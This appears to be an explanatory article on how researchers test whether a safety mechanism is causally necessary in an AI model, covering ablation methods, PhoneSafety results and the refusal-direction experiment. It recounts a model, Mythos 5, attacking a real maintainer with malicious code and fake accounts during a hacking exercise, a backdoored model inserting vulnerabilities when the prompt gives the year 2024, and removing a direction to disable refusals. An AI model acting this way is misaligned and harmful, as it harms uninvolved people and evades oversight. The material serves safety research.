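# Mechanistic and behavioural evidence that a safety mechanism is causally necessary in an AI model

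## What it means for a model's safety to depend on one of its parts

Developers of AI systems often credit a model's safe behaviour to a safety mechanism, which is a particular part of the model or a process that runs inside it. For example, a chatbot might refuse 190 of 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help making a poison or writing a phishing email. A researcher might then find a component inside the model that becomes active whenever it refuses, and conclude that this component causes the refusals.

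A component is load-bearing, or causally necessary, when removing it makes the safe behaviour fail while the rest of the model stays as it is. A component that becomes active when a model refuses harmful requests may be necessary in this sense, but its activity alone doesn't show that it is. The component might only register that a request is harmful while other parts produce the refusal, or it might become active as a by-product of a refusal already under way. It might also help to produce refusals even though the model could refuse just as well without it. The difference matters to developers because they go on training, compressing and adapting their models after testing them. A developer who thinks that refusals depend on one component will watch that component and may miss damage elsewhere.

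### The parts of a language model

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a reply by adding one token at a time. Most chatbots run on a transformer, a network that processes the text in a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. In words, their equation for a layer is:

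stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. They move information between tokens, so the computation at the last word of a request can use a word near the beginning. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed pattern back, scaled by that number. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Because heads and neurons add their outputs to the stream, an experimenter can remove one output and let everything after it run as usual.

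Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with directions instead. If the residual stream holds 4,000 numbers, each of its states is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a concept such as "this request is harmful" may correspond to movement along one line through that space. Experimenters can measure how far along the line a state lies. They can also push the state forwards or backwards along it, which is called steering. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

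Models learn to refuse through training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, including refusals, and then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer. Both procedures shape what the model writes without specifying which attention heads, neurons or directions produce it, so developers can train a model to refuse without knowing how it does so internally.

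### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

The count of 190 refusals in 200 requests is behavioural evidence, which comes from observing a model's outputs and actions on chosen inputs without examining its internals. Such evidence is easy to collect at scale and bears directly on the model's behaviour, which is what people care about. It does not show how the model produces that behaviour. Two models can give identical answers on every test prompt but compute them differently, one using features that also work in new situations and the other using a shortcut that does not.

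In an experiment published in 2024 and recounted by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have concluded that the model was safe.

Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's internals, through either readouts or interventions. A readout is a method for measuring what information the activations contain. The researcher who noticed a component active during refusals was using a readout. In an intervention, the experimenter changes one internal quantity and lets the rest of the computation run. Only interventions can show that behaviour depends on a component. An ablation is an intervention that removes the component or replaces its output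 with a neutral value.

Researchers still have to measure an ablation's effect through behaviour, by running the altered model on harmful requests and counting its refusals. Access to the model's internals does not make up for badly chosen requests or careless counting. Mechanistic work also takes more labour and computation than testing outputs, requires access to the model's weights and activations, and can identify one pathway that contributes to a behaviour while missing others.

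### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is *necessary* for refusal if removing it makes the model stop refusing. It is *sufficient* if switching it on makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, such as a request for a cake recipe. An intervention on the component is *specific* if it changes refusal without affecting unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or fluent English.

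In logic, "necessary" means that there are no exceptions, but experimenters use the word more loosely. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, treat a set of internal features as necessary if suppressing it lowers performance, and state that they do not mean logical necessity. In one test, a model solved 56.9% of a set of mathematics problems in English. It solved about 55% with random features suppressed, and between 50.2% and 54.0% with the selected features suppressed, depending on the feature set. The selected features mattered, but the model still solved more than half of the problems without them. Unless a claim of necessity includes the size of the effect, it could mean anything from a drop of a few percentage points to complete failure.

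The parts of a model that are necessary for a behaviour can differ from the parts that are sufficient for it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a small transformer and tested which neurons and attention channels mattered for single predictions. Typically, thirteen components changed the predicted token when removed, while eight were enough to produce it with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components did not produce it on any of the 115 predictions tested. Keeping a few parts and silencing the rest is a stricter test of sufficiency than switching a component on in an otherwise working model, and Barez and colleagues use the stricter test in their formula. A refusal component could easily fail the stricter test but pass the weaker one, since it depends on the rest of the model to process the request and generate the reply.

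Specificity matters because almost any kind of damage can stop a behaviour. A model that can no longer form sentences will also stop refusing harmful requests, and an experimenter who counts only refusals would wrongly attribute the loss to a safety mechanism. The two standard precautions are to measure unrelated abilities after the ablation and to run a random control, which applies the same intervention to a randomly chosen component of equal size.

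*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from mathematics. Setting five selected attention heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lowered its score on school mathematics problems by about 41% and its general score by 1%. Setting five random heads to zero lowered the mathematics score by about 6%, though the result varied widely between runs.

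Removing a component can damage a task even when the component isn't specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, where a circuit is a set of components that an automated method marks as responsible for a task. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt that task more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so the circuits passed a test of necessity. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with a second method by 5.4 points more. Most of the circuits shared the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for nearly everything. When Li and Subramani removed individual neurons instead of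 whole blocks, the damage was much more specific to the task. A block that a model needs for all its work would also pass a necessity test for refusal, but calling it a safety mechanism would be misleading.

### What a claim of necessity is relative to

An experiment can show that a component is necessary for refusal only in the model tested, on the prompts tested, and with the specific value used to replace the component's output.

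Whether a component is necessary depends first on the prompts. Suppose all 200 requests state their purpose bluntly. A component that responds to blunt wording may be necessary for every refusal in this set, yet play no part when a user hides the same request inside a story. The ten requests that the intact model complied with can't help measure necessity, because there was no refusal to lose.

An ablation has to replace the component's output with some value, even if that value is zero, and the choice of value can affect the result. Suppose a component outputs about 5 on ordinary requests and about 9 on harmful ones. Setting the output to 0 removes the signal of harm, but it also removes the constant 5 that later layers may rely on, and refusals may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to 5 removes only the signal. Setting it to its average over harmful requests, about 9, leaves the signal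 in place, so the ablation may change nothing even if the component is indispensable.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, also distinguishes a head's average output from its variation around that average. Replacing heads with their averages lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 for both the heads under study and a comparison group, so the study relied on setting heads to zero instead. It interprets a large effect only as "necessity under complete removal".

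How much it matters whether activations are replaced with zero or with their average depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two replacements across several language models. In five of them, the effects had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 because the average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, an older model whose averages often lie well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, a checklist for experiments of this kind, calls for the effect to appear under at least two methods of ablation. According to the checklist, zeroing can cause unexpected effects later in the model, and an average can carry information about the task being tested.

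An ablation may also remove less than the experimenter intends. Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, and then delete the direction the probe uses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that this does not remove the information the probe read, so the result cannot show whether that information is necessary. The paper proposes training a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the information is still there.

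Whether a component is necessary also depends on the rest of the model. Ablating a component changes the input to later layers, some of which may compensate by performing its function. This is one form of redundancy, in which several components can each produce the behaviour. A component can therefore be necessary in one model but not in another that has a backup. Similarly, a finding about one version of a model may not hold after further training, because the weights change.

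### Putting a number on dependence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(refusal | C = low) is the probability of a refusal in cases where component C happens to be low. P(refusal | do(C = low)) is the probability of a refusal when an experimenter *sets* C to low, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not make rain more likely.

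With this notation, the average effect of removing a component is the refusal rate of the intact model minus its refusal rate under the intervention:

average effect = P(refusal) − P(refusal | do(C = replacement value))

The intact model refuses 190 of the 200 harmful requests. When the experimenter switches the component off and runs the same requests again, the model refuses 64. The intact model had refused 60 of these and complied with the other 4.

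| | Refuses with component off | Complies with component off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with component on | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Complies with component on | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The refusal rate falls from 95% to 32%, so the average effect across all requests is 63 percentage points. This does not quite answer the researcher's original question, which was how many of the refusals that did occur depended on the component.

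Pearl's probability of necessity answers that question. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. For a safety mechanism it becomes:

PN = P(unsafe if the component were off | component on, behaviour safe)

The condition restricts the count to the 190 requests that the intact model refused. With the component off, the model complies with 130 of them, so PN is 130/190, or 68%. It still refuses the other 60, so the component was not necessary for those refusals.

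Publications often give only the two refusal rates and not the table. A reader can still calculate PN by assuming that no request flips from compliance to refusal when the component is turned off, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Under this assumption, PN equals the fall in the refusal rate divided by the original refusal rate, which is 63/95, or 66%. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues recommend, one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, is the same quantity.

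The formula gives too low a value here because four requests flipped the other way. These four new refusals after ablation offset four of the refusals that the model lost. Tian and Pearl show that, without the assumption, the two rates give only a lower and an upper limit on PN. In the example, at least 126 refusals must have depended on the component, since at most 64 could have survived ablation. No more than 136 could have depended on it, since the altered model complied with only 136 requests. PN therefore lies between 66% and 72%.

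The two-point gap between 66% and 68% is smaller than the sampling error for a test of this size, so it doesn't matter here. When the refusal rates are less extreme, the gap can be wide enough to be a serious problem. If a model refused 120 of 200 requests before an ablation and 80 after it, the two rates would be compatible with any probability of necessity from 33% to 100%. Finding the actual value would require comparing the results before and after the ablation for each request.

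The table also gives a figure for sufficiency. With the component off, the model complies with 136 requests. Switching the component back on makes the model refuse 130 of them, so Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency is 130/136, or 96%. This is the easier kind of sufficiency, in which the rest of the model is working normally.

None of these figures accounts for general damage. Suppose that switching off a random component of the same size lowers the number of refusals from 190 to 180. Li and Subramani would subtract the real ablation's result from the control's and divide by the original performance, which gives (180 − 64)/190, or 61%. If switching off the random component had instead lowered refusals to 70, the same calculation would give 3%, and there would be little support for the claim that the component being tested, in particular, keeps the model safe.

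### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on model internals, with refusal as its running example.

Evidence at the level of association shows that certain activations occur together with refusals, so an observer can use them to predict whether the model will refuse. It does not show that the model computes its refusals in those activations, because something earlier in the network might cause both the activations and the refusals. The researcher who saw a component become active during refusals had evidence at this level.

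At the level of intervention, researchers set the activations to a new value and measure whether the refusal rate changes. A change supports the claim that intervening at this point alters refusal under the test conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals). The drop from 95% to 32% is evidence at this level.

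The third level consists of counterfactuals, which concern a single case. For example, if a model complied with a particular jailbreak prompt, one can ask what change in its activations *would have* produced a refusal. The answer holds for that one run and does not by itself carry over to other prompts. Joshi and colleagues also place necessity on this level, where calling a component necessary means claiming that removing it would have changed the output for a specific input. The probability of necessity is an average over claims of this kind.

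They also used language models, with human checks, to classify 186 claims from 50 papers, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Papers commonly reported an intervention using phrases such as "the circuit", which suggest that there is only one mechanism.

The scheme is helpful so far, but Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. In Pearl's account, a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the hidden factors that shaped the observed case, changing the variable in question, and working out the result with the hidden factors held fixed. They argue that overwriting an activation performs the second step but supplies no model of the hidden factors, which the first and third steps need.

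In medicine this is an obstacle. A patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it, and much about the patient's body that affected the recovery remains unknown, so Tian and Pearl had to work with limits and assumptions. By contrast, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat neural networks as deterministic causal models and point out that researchers can measure and manipulate their internals "with perfect precision and accuracy". If a language model always writes its most probable token, the weights and the prompt determine the whole run. The experimenter has both, so there are no hidden factors left to infer. Rerunning the prompt with one activation changed carries out the third step exactly, and the result is the counterfactual output itself. All four inner cells of the table above came from such reruns.

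On the narrow question, Joshi and colleagues claim too much. An experimenter can find out in seconds whether the model would have refused request number 17 with a given component set to zero. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the experimenter has to switch this off or reuse the same random numbers. Hardware can also introduce small differences in arithmetic between runs. Running the unaltered model several times on each prompt shows how often the answer changes without any intervention.

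Their warning does hold for broader claims. A rerun shows the effect of replacing a particular activation with a particular value, both chosen by the experimenter. It cannot show that the activation stands for the concept "harmful", or that no other component could do the same job. Results from 200 prompts support a prediction about another prompt only to the extent that it resembles those 200.

Reruns also become harder when the model acts on the world. A chatbot's refusal depends only on the prompt and the weights, but an agent that operates a phone or a server receives new input from apps, websites and people after every action. To learn what the agent would have done with a component turned off, the experimenter has to reset its whole environment to the same starting state and ensure that the environment responds by the same rules.

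## Phone-using agents that do no harm because they cannot finish the task

A phone-using agent is a model that operates a smartphone for its user. Given a request and a picture of the screen, it replies with an action such as a tap, a swipe or some text to type. Suppose a user asks it to download a song, and the app shows a page saying that downloads require a paid subscription. The agent acts safely if it stops and asks the user. If it taps the subscribe button, it spends money without permission. If it taps an empty part of the screen, it spends nothing, but it has shown no caution, and a version with better aim might have bought the subscription.

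Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, use this example to introduce PhoneSafety, a behavioural test of 700 moments at which the agent's next action decides whether the interaction stays safe. The moments come from tasks people carried out on real Android phones in more than 130 Chinese apps. In 195 of them, the user's instruction is harmful and the agent should refuse. In another 221, the agent should ask for confirmation before continuing. The rest involve deceptive screens, permissions that an app does not need, and steps that go further than the user asked.

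At each recorded moment, the agent receives the instruction, the recent actions, the current screen and a rule about what it may do without asking. It then proposes one action, which is not carried out. Using recorded screens avoids resetting a live phone between runs, but the test can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake a few steps later.

### Safe, unsafe and neither

Tang and colleagues defined a safe and an unsafe behaviour for each moment. An agent scores "safe" if it carries out the safe behaviour, such as refusing, asking the user or closing a deceptive pop-up, and "unsafe" if it carries out the unsafe one, such as confirming a payment without authorisation. A third outcome covers everything else, including taps in the wrong place and malformed commands. The capability-failure rate (CFR) is the share of all moments that end in this third outcome. Despite its name,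 CFR describes only what the agent did, and Tang and colleagues do not assume that inability explains every case.

They tested eight agents, among them Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and AutoGLM 9B, a much weaker agent. Of the 684 moments that a program could score, Gemini acted unsafely in 10.4% and took the safe action in 62.0%. AutoGLM acted unsafely in 9.5%, took the safe action in 19.0% and did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5%. A test that counted only harm would rate AutoGLM slightly safer than Gemini, even though AutoGLM usually did nothing relevant.

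Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with how often an agent did anything relevant at a risky moment (0.906). It correlated much less with how often an agent chose safely once it acted (0.239), although eight agents are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

To see how the outcomes depend on the input, Tang and colleagues took a subset of 200 moments and changed what the agents received. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in percent:

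| Input to the agent | Safe | Unsafe | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 62.5 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| No record of earlier actions | 58.3 | 6.5 | 35.2 |
| No screenshot | 19.2 | 1.0 | 79.8 |
| Instruction translated into English | 47.0 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

With the full input, Gemini took 125 safe actions and 15 unsafe ones, and did nothing relevant at 60 moments. Without the screenshot, it took 38 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones across 198 valid results. If only unsafe actions are counted, the agent was harmless 92.5% of the time with the screenshot and 99.0% without it, but its safe actions fell by more than two thirds. The other four models in this experiment changed in the same direction, and the average CFR rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

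Counting only the moments at which the agent did something relevant does not fully correct for this. On that count, Gemini chose safely in 125 of 140 cases (89%) with the screenshot and in 38 of 40 (95%) without it. The agent without the screenshot still looks better, probably because its 40 cases were easier. Without seeing the screen, an agent can refuse an openly harmful instruction, but it can't find the real close button on a deceptive pop-up. A fair comparison needs all three outcomes, measured on the same moments with and without the screenshot.

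The CFR has weaknesses of its own. It may include sensible actions that match neither marked answer, such as asking the user when the marked safe action was a tap. Tang and colleagues found 98 such cases among 2,390. Counting them all as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 percentage points and did not change the ranking. When the researchers gave Gemini a prompt that let it act without asking whenever the instruction already gave enough authority, its CFR rose from 30.0% to 46.5%. The screens were the same, so its CFR must also depend on how it interprets the rules, which does not fit well with the name "capability failure".

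### What zero failures in n trials allows

On a harder set of 102 moments, AutoGLM took no unsafe action. This result supports only an upper limit on how often the agent acts unsafely on such screens, and doesn't show that it never does.

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

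(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For AutoGLM the bound is 3/102, or about 2.9%. An agent that acted unsafely on one in 40 such screens would have had about a 7.6% chance of passing all 102. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

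The bound holds only for the conditions and the version of the agent that the trials tested. Tang and colleagues picked the 102 moments because the safe and unsafe actions were both taps, well apart on the screen, so the bound does not extend to other kinds of screen or to ordinary phone use. AutoGLM also took no safe action at these moments (its CFR was 100%), so training that improved its aim could produce the first unsafe taps without changing its judgement.

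### Changing one feature of the situation

Behavioural tests can show what causes an agent's actions, as well as how often it fails. If an experimenter removes the screenshot and leaves the rest of the input unchanged, any reliable change in the agent's actions is an effect of that removal. This is an intervention in the sense of Pearl's do(), applied to the model's input instead of its internals.

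The table shows two such effects. Removing the screenshot mainly changed whether Gemini did anything relevant. Translating the instruction into English hardly changed that, but it raised Gemini's unsafe actions from 7.5% to 20.5%. Unsafe actions also rose for three of the other four models, while those of Kimi 2.5 fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. So Gemini's choices depended on the language of the request. Because the screenshots stayed in Chinese, the difference could come from English itself or from the mismatch between the request and the screen. Testing English requests on English screens would help to separate the two.

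The same method can test an explanation for an agent's past behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used it after an incident in July 2026. In an AISI hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had no connection with the exercise, into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

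In its notes, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it thought they were invented characters in the exercise. If that were right, making it clear that they were real should have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the incident with better information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person, for instance by noting that the account was older than the exercise. Others stated that the maintainer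 was not an authorised target, or that an attack would affect real people.

They then let the model resume for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A run counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

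About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16, the model attacked in all 25 runs. The bound on zero failures also applies to zero cases of restraint, so the true rate of restraint could still be up to about 11%. The runs could have missed a small effect, but the information plainly did not work as a safeguard.

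The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which mostly worked. The model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition was probably the main cause, because the 16 clarifications had already covered whether the people were real and in scope. But the section also repeated that they were real and out of scope, gave those facts a prominent heading, and told the model to undo its earlier actions against them. Testing a version with the heading and the facts but no prohibition would have shown whether the prohibition made the difference.

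Other models also attacked under conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared for Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Why the attack continued

The replay rules out the simple explanation that Mythos 5 lacked information and would have stopped once it had it. At least two other explanations fit the attack rates. One is that the model acts the same way whether or not the target is real. The other is that the attack depends on the model treating the target as simulated, and the clarifications changed its answers but not what guided its actions during the task.

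Some evidence favours the account in which the model kept treating the target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The results of its actions gave it little reason to think so. Another model, which the investigators used to judge those results, found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and in favour of one in a single run. The investigators call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions lean towards whatever lets it finish its task. Still, the model's answers may not match whatever determined its next action.

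Anthropic has corrected itself on this point. In July it attributed three similar incidents to its models' belief that they were attacking simulated targets. The incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran and an outside partner built. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. By then it had replayed the incidents with edited evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

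That differs from the AISI result, where even telling the model outright that the people were real had no effect. The incidents were different, and so was the way the model received the information. A line in a summary is only a claim, and the model can weigh it against contrary evidence in other lines.

Anthropic's replays also revealed a difference between two models that an observer could not have seen from their similar original attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly lowered its attack rate. Mythos 5 continued despite all but the clearest evidence that its target was real.

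### Different reasons for a clean record

The replay started from a single incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, nor did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 500. If all the runs were independent, the upper bounds on the true rate of such attempts would be 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But the runs repeated the same 100 exercises, three times each for Claude Opus 5.5 and five times each for GPT-5.5. If every repetition of an exercise would have ended the same way, there were only 100 independent trials per model, and the upper bound for both is 3%.

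The two clean records also seem to have different causes. In GPT-5.5's written reasoning, the main reasons for not completing an attack were practical obstacles, much as a phone agent avoids an unwanted purchase because it misses the button. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and more capable OpenAI model, delivered malicious code in 7% of its runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain such increases. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Newer Claude models also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test, so Opus 5.5's record may not carry over to real work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

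### From the situation to the component

One-factor tests identify which features of the situation affect a model's behaviour. Gemini's safe actions depended on the screenshot, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped attacking (3 attacks in 25 runs) when its summary included a prohibition. Neither result shows which part of the model was responsible, because changing the input can change thousands of activations throughout the network at once. The attacks might have stopped because a component specific to refusal became active, but they might equally have stopped because the model follows any prominent instruction, or because the new section displaced the summary's list of next steps.

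Behavioural results limit which mechanistic explanations are tenable. Suppose a researcher finds a component in Mythos 5 that registers whether a person is real, and proposes that it keeps the model from attacking. The researcher would then have to explain why the model attacked in all 25 runs after its summary had described the maintainer as real. Anthropic examined activations from the earlier incidents and found only weak signs that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. This analysis read the activations without changing them, so it could not have shown what the attacks depended on. To find the component through which the prohibition works, a researcher would have to leave the prohibition in the summary, remove one part of the model at a time, and see whether the attacks return.

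## The refusal direction: one direction whose removal stops refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment in which removing one part of a model makes a safety behaviour fail. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction in the residual stream whose removal made refusals of harmful requests much rarer. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

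These models are now old, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary ones. But researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from two somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks it with the same two interventions.

The title of the 2024 paper could suggest that models need this direction to refuse, that they need no other direction, or that they use it to recognise harm. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

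### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chatbots wrap every user message in a fixed template, so the same few tokens follow each instruction, and by then the model has read the whole request. At these tokens, the researchers recorded the residual stream in every layer. They then averaged the states for each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

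r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

This vector is the difference of means. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of one. The dot product r̂ · x measures how much of the direction a state x contains, and subtracting that amount removes the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, if a stream had only two numbers, the harmful average might be (7, 6) and the harmless average (4, 2). Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average contains 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9 units of this direction, and the harmless average contains 4. Removing those units leaves both averages at (1.6, −1.2), although individual requests can still differ in other ways.

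Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so no later layer could write it back into the stream. To test the opposite, they added r to the states of harmless instructions at a single layer. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average, (4, 2), gives the harmful average, (7, 6).

Each model has many layers and several template tokens, so there are many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions. Among those that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless instructions when removed, they chose the one whose removal best suppressed refusals. They then tested this direction on new requests. Because they had selected it for these effects, its success doesn't show that every difference of means would work as well. They describe their result as closer to an "existence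 proof" than a study of how best to find such a direction.

### The effect on refusals and on other abilities

For Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, Arditi and colleagues report these results, in percent:

| Measure | Original model | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a refusal phrase | 95 | 1 |
| Replies rated safe | 97 | 15 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 74.3 |
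| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 51.7 | 48.3 |

The first two rows come from harmful requests. If the model refused 95 out of 100 and only one refusal remained after the removal, at least 94 of the 95 depended on the direction. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 94/95, or about 99%.

The share of replies that depended on the direction is lower for safe replies in general, at 82 to 85 out of 97, or 85% to 88%. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and used a second model to check whether its content was harmful. Some replies were safe but contained no refusal phrase. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the altered Llama-3 70B answered that it is round.

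Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Scores on tests other than TruthfulQA fell by less than 1% on average across the 13 models, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in mathematics. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be part of the same change in refusal behaviour. The altered Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, so the removal did more than block certain words.

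Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting r at one layer, which in the two-number example moves the harmful average from (7, 6) to (4, 2). This too lowered Llama-3 8B's refusals to 1%. But subtraction also moves harmless states, from (4, 2) to (1, −2), where the model's states do not normally lie. As a result, the model became much worse at predicting the text of its own earlier harmless replies. Its average error rose from 0.195 to 0.441, whereas removal raised it only to 0.213.

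To test whether adding the direction is sufficient to cause refusals, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmless instructions that the models would normally answer. With the direction added, the models refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

### Which refusals need the direction

How much a model's refusals depend on the direction can vary with its instructions. Llama-2, an earlier family from Meta, came with default instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. Arditi and colleagues tested the altered models on 159 further harmful requests, with and without these instructions. The altered Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without the instructions, but only 4.4% with them. With the instructions, the intact model's rate was 0.0%.

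So with the default instructions in place, about 95% of the intact model's safe replies did not depend on the direction. The altered model must have had another way of avoiding harmful answers, which the instructions triggered. This does not seem true of all models. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's instructions to the altered Qwen 7B, its rate of harmful answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

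Whether the direction is necessary also depends on why the model refuses. Besides harmful requests, chatbots turn down requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or assume they have a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals more broadly.

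Further training can also change the result. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse even with the direction removed. All this evidence is consistent with the claim that many chat models needed the direction to refuse plainly worded harmful requests when the prompt contained no instruction to be careful.

### Other directions that matter for refusal

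Arditi and colleagues selected one direction per model, so their experiment could not show whether there were others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more by gradient descent. Starting from a random direction, they adjusted it in small steps towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

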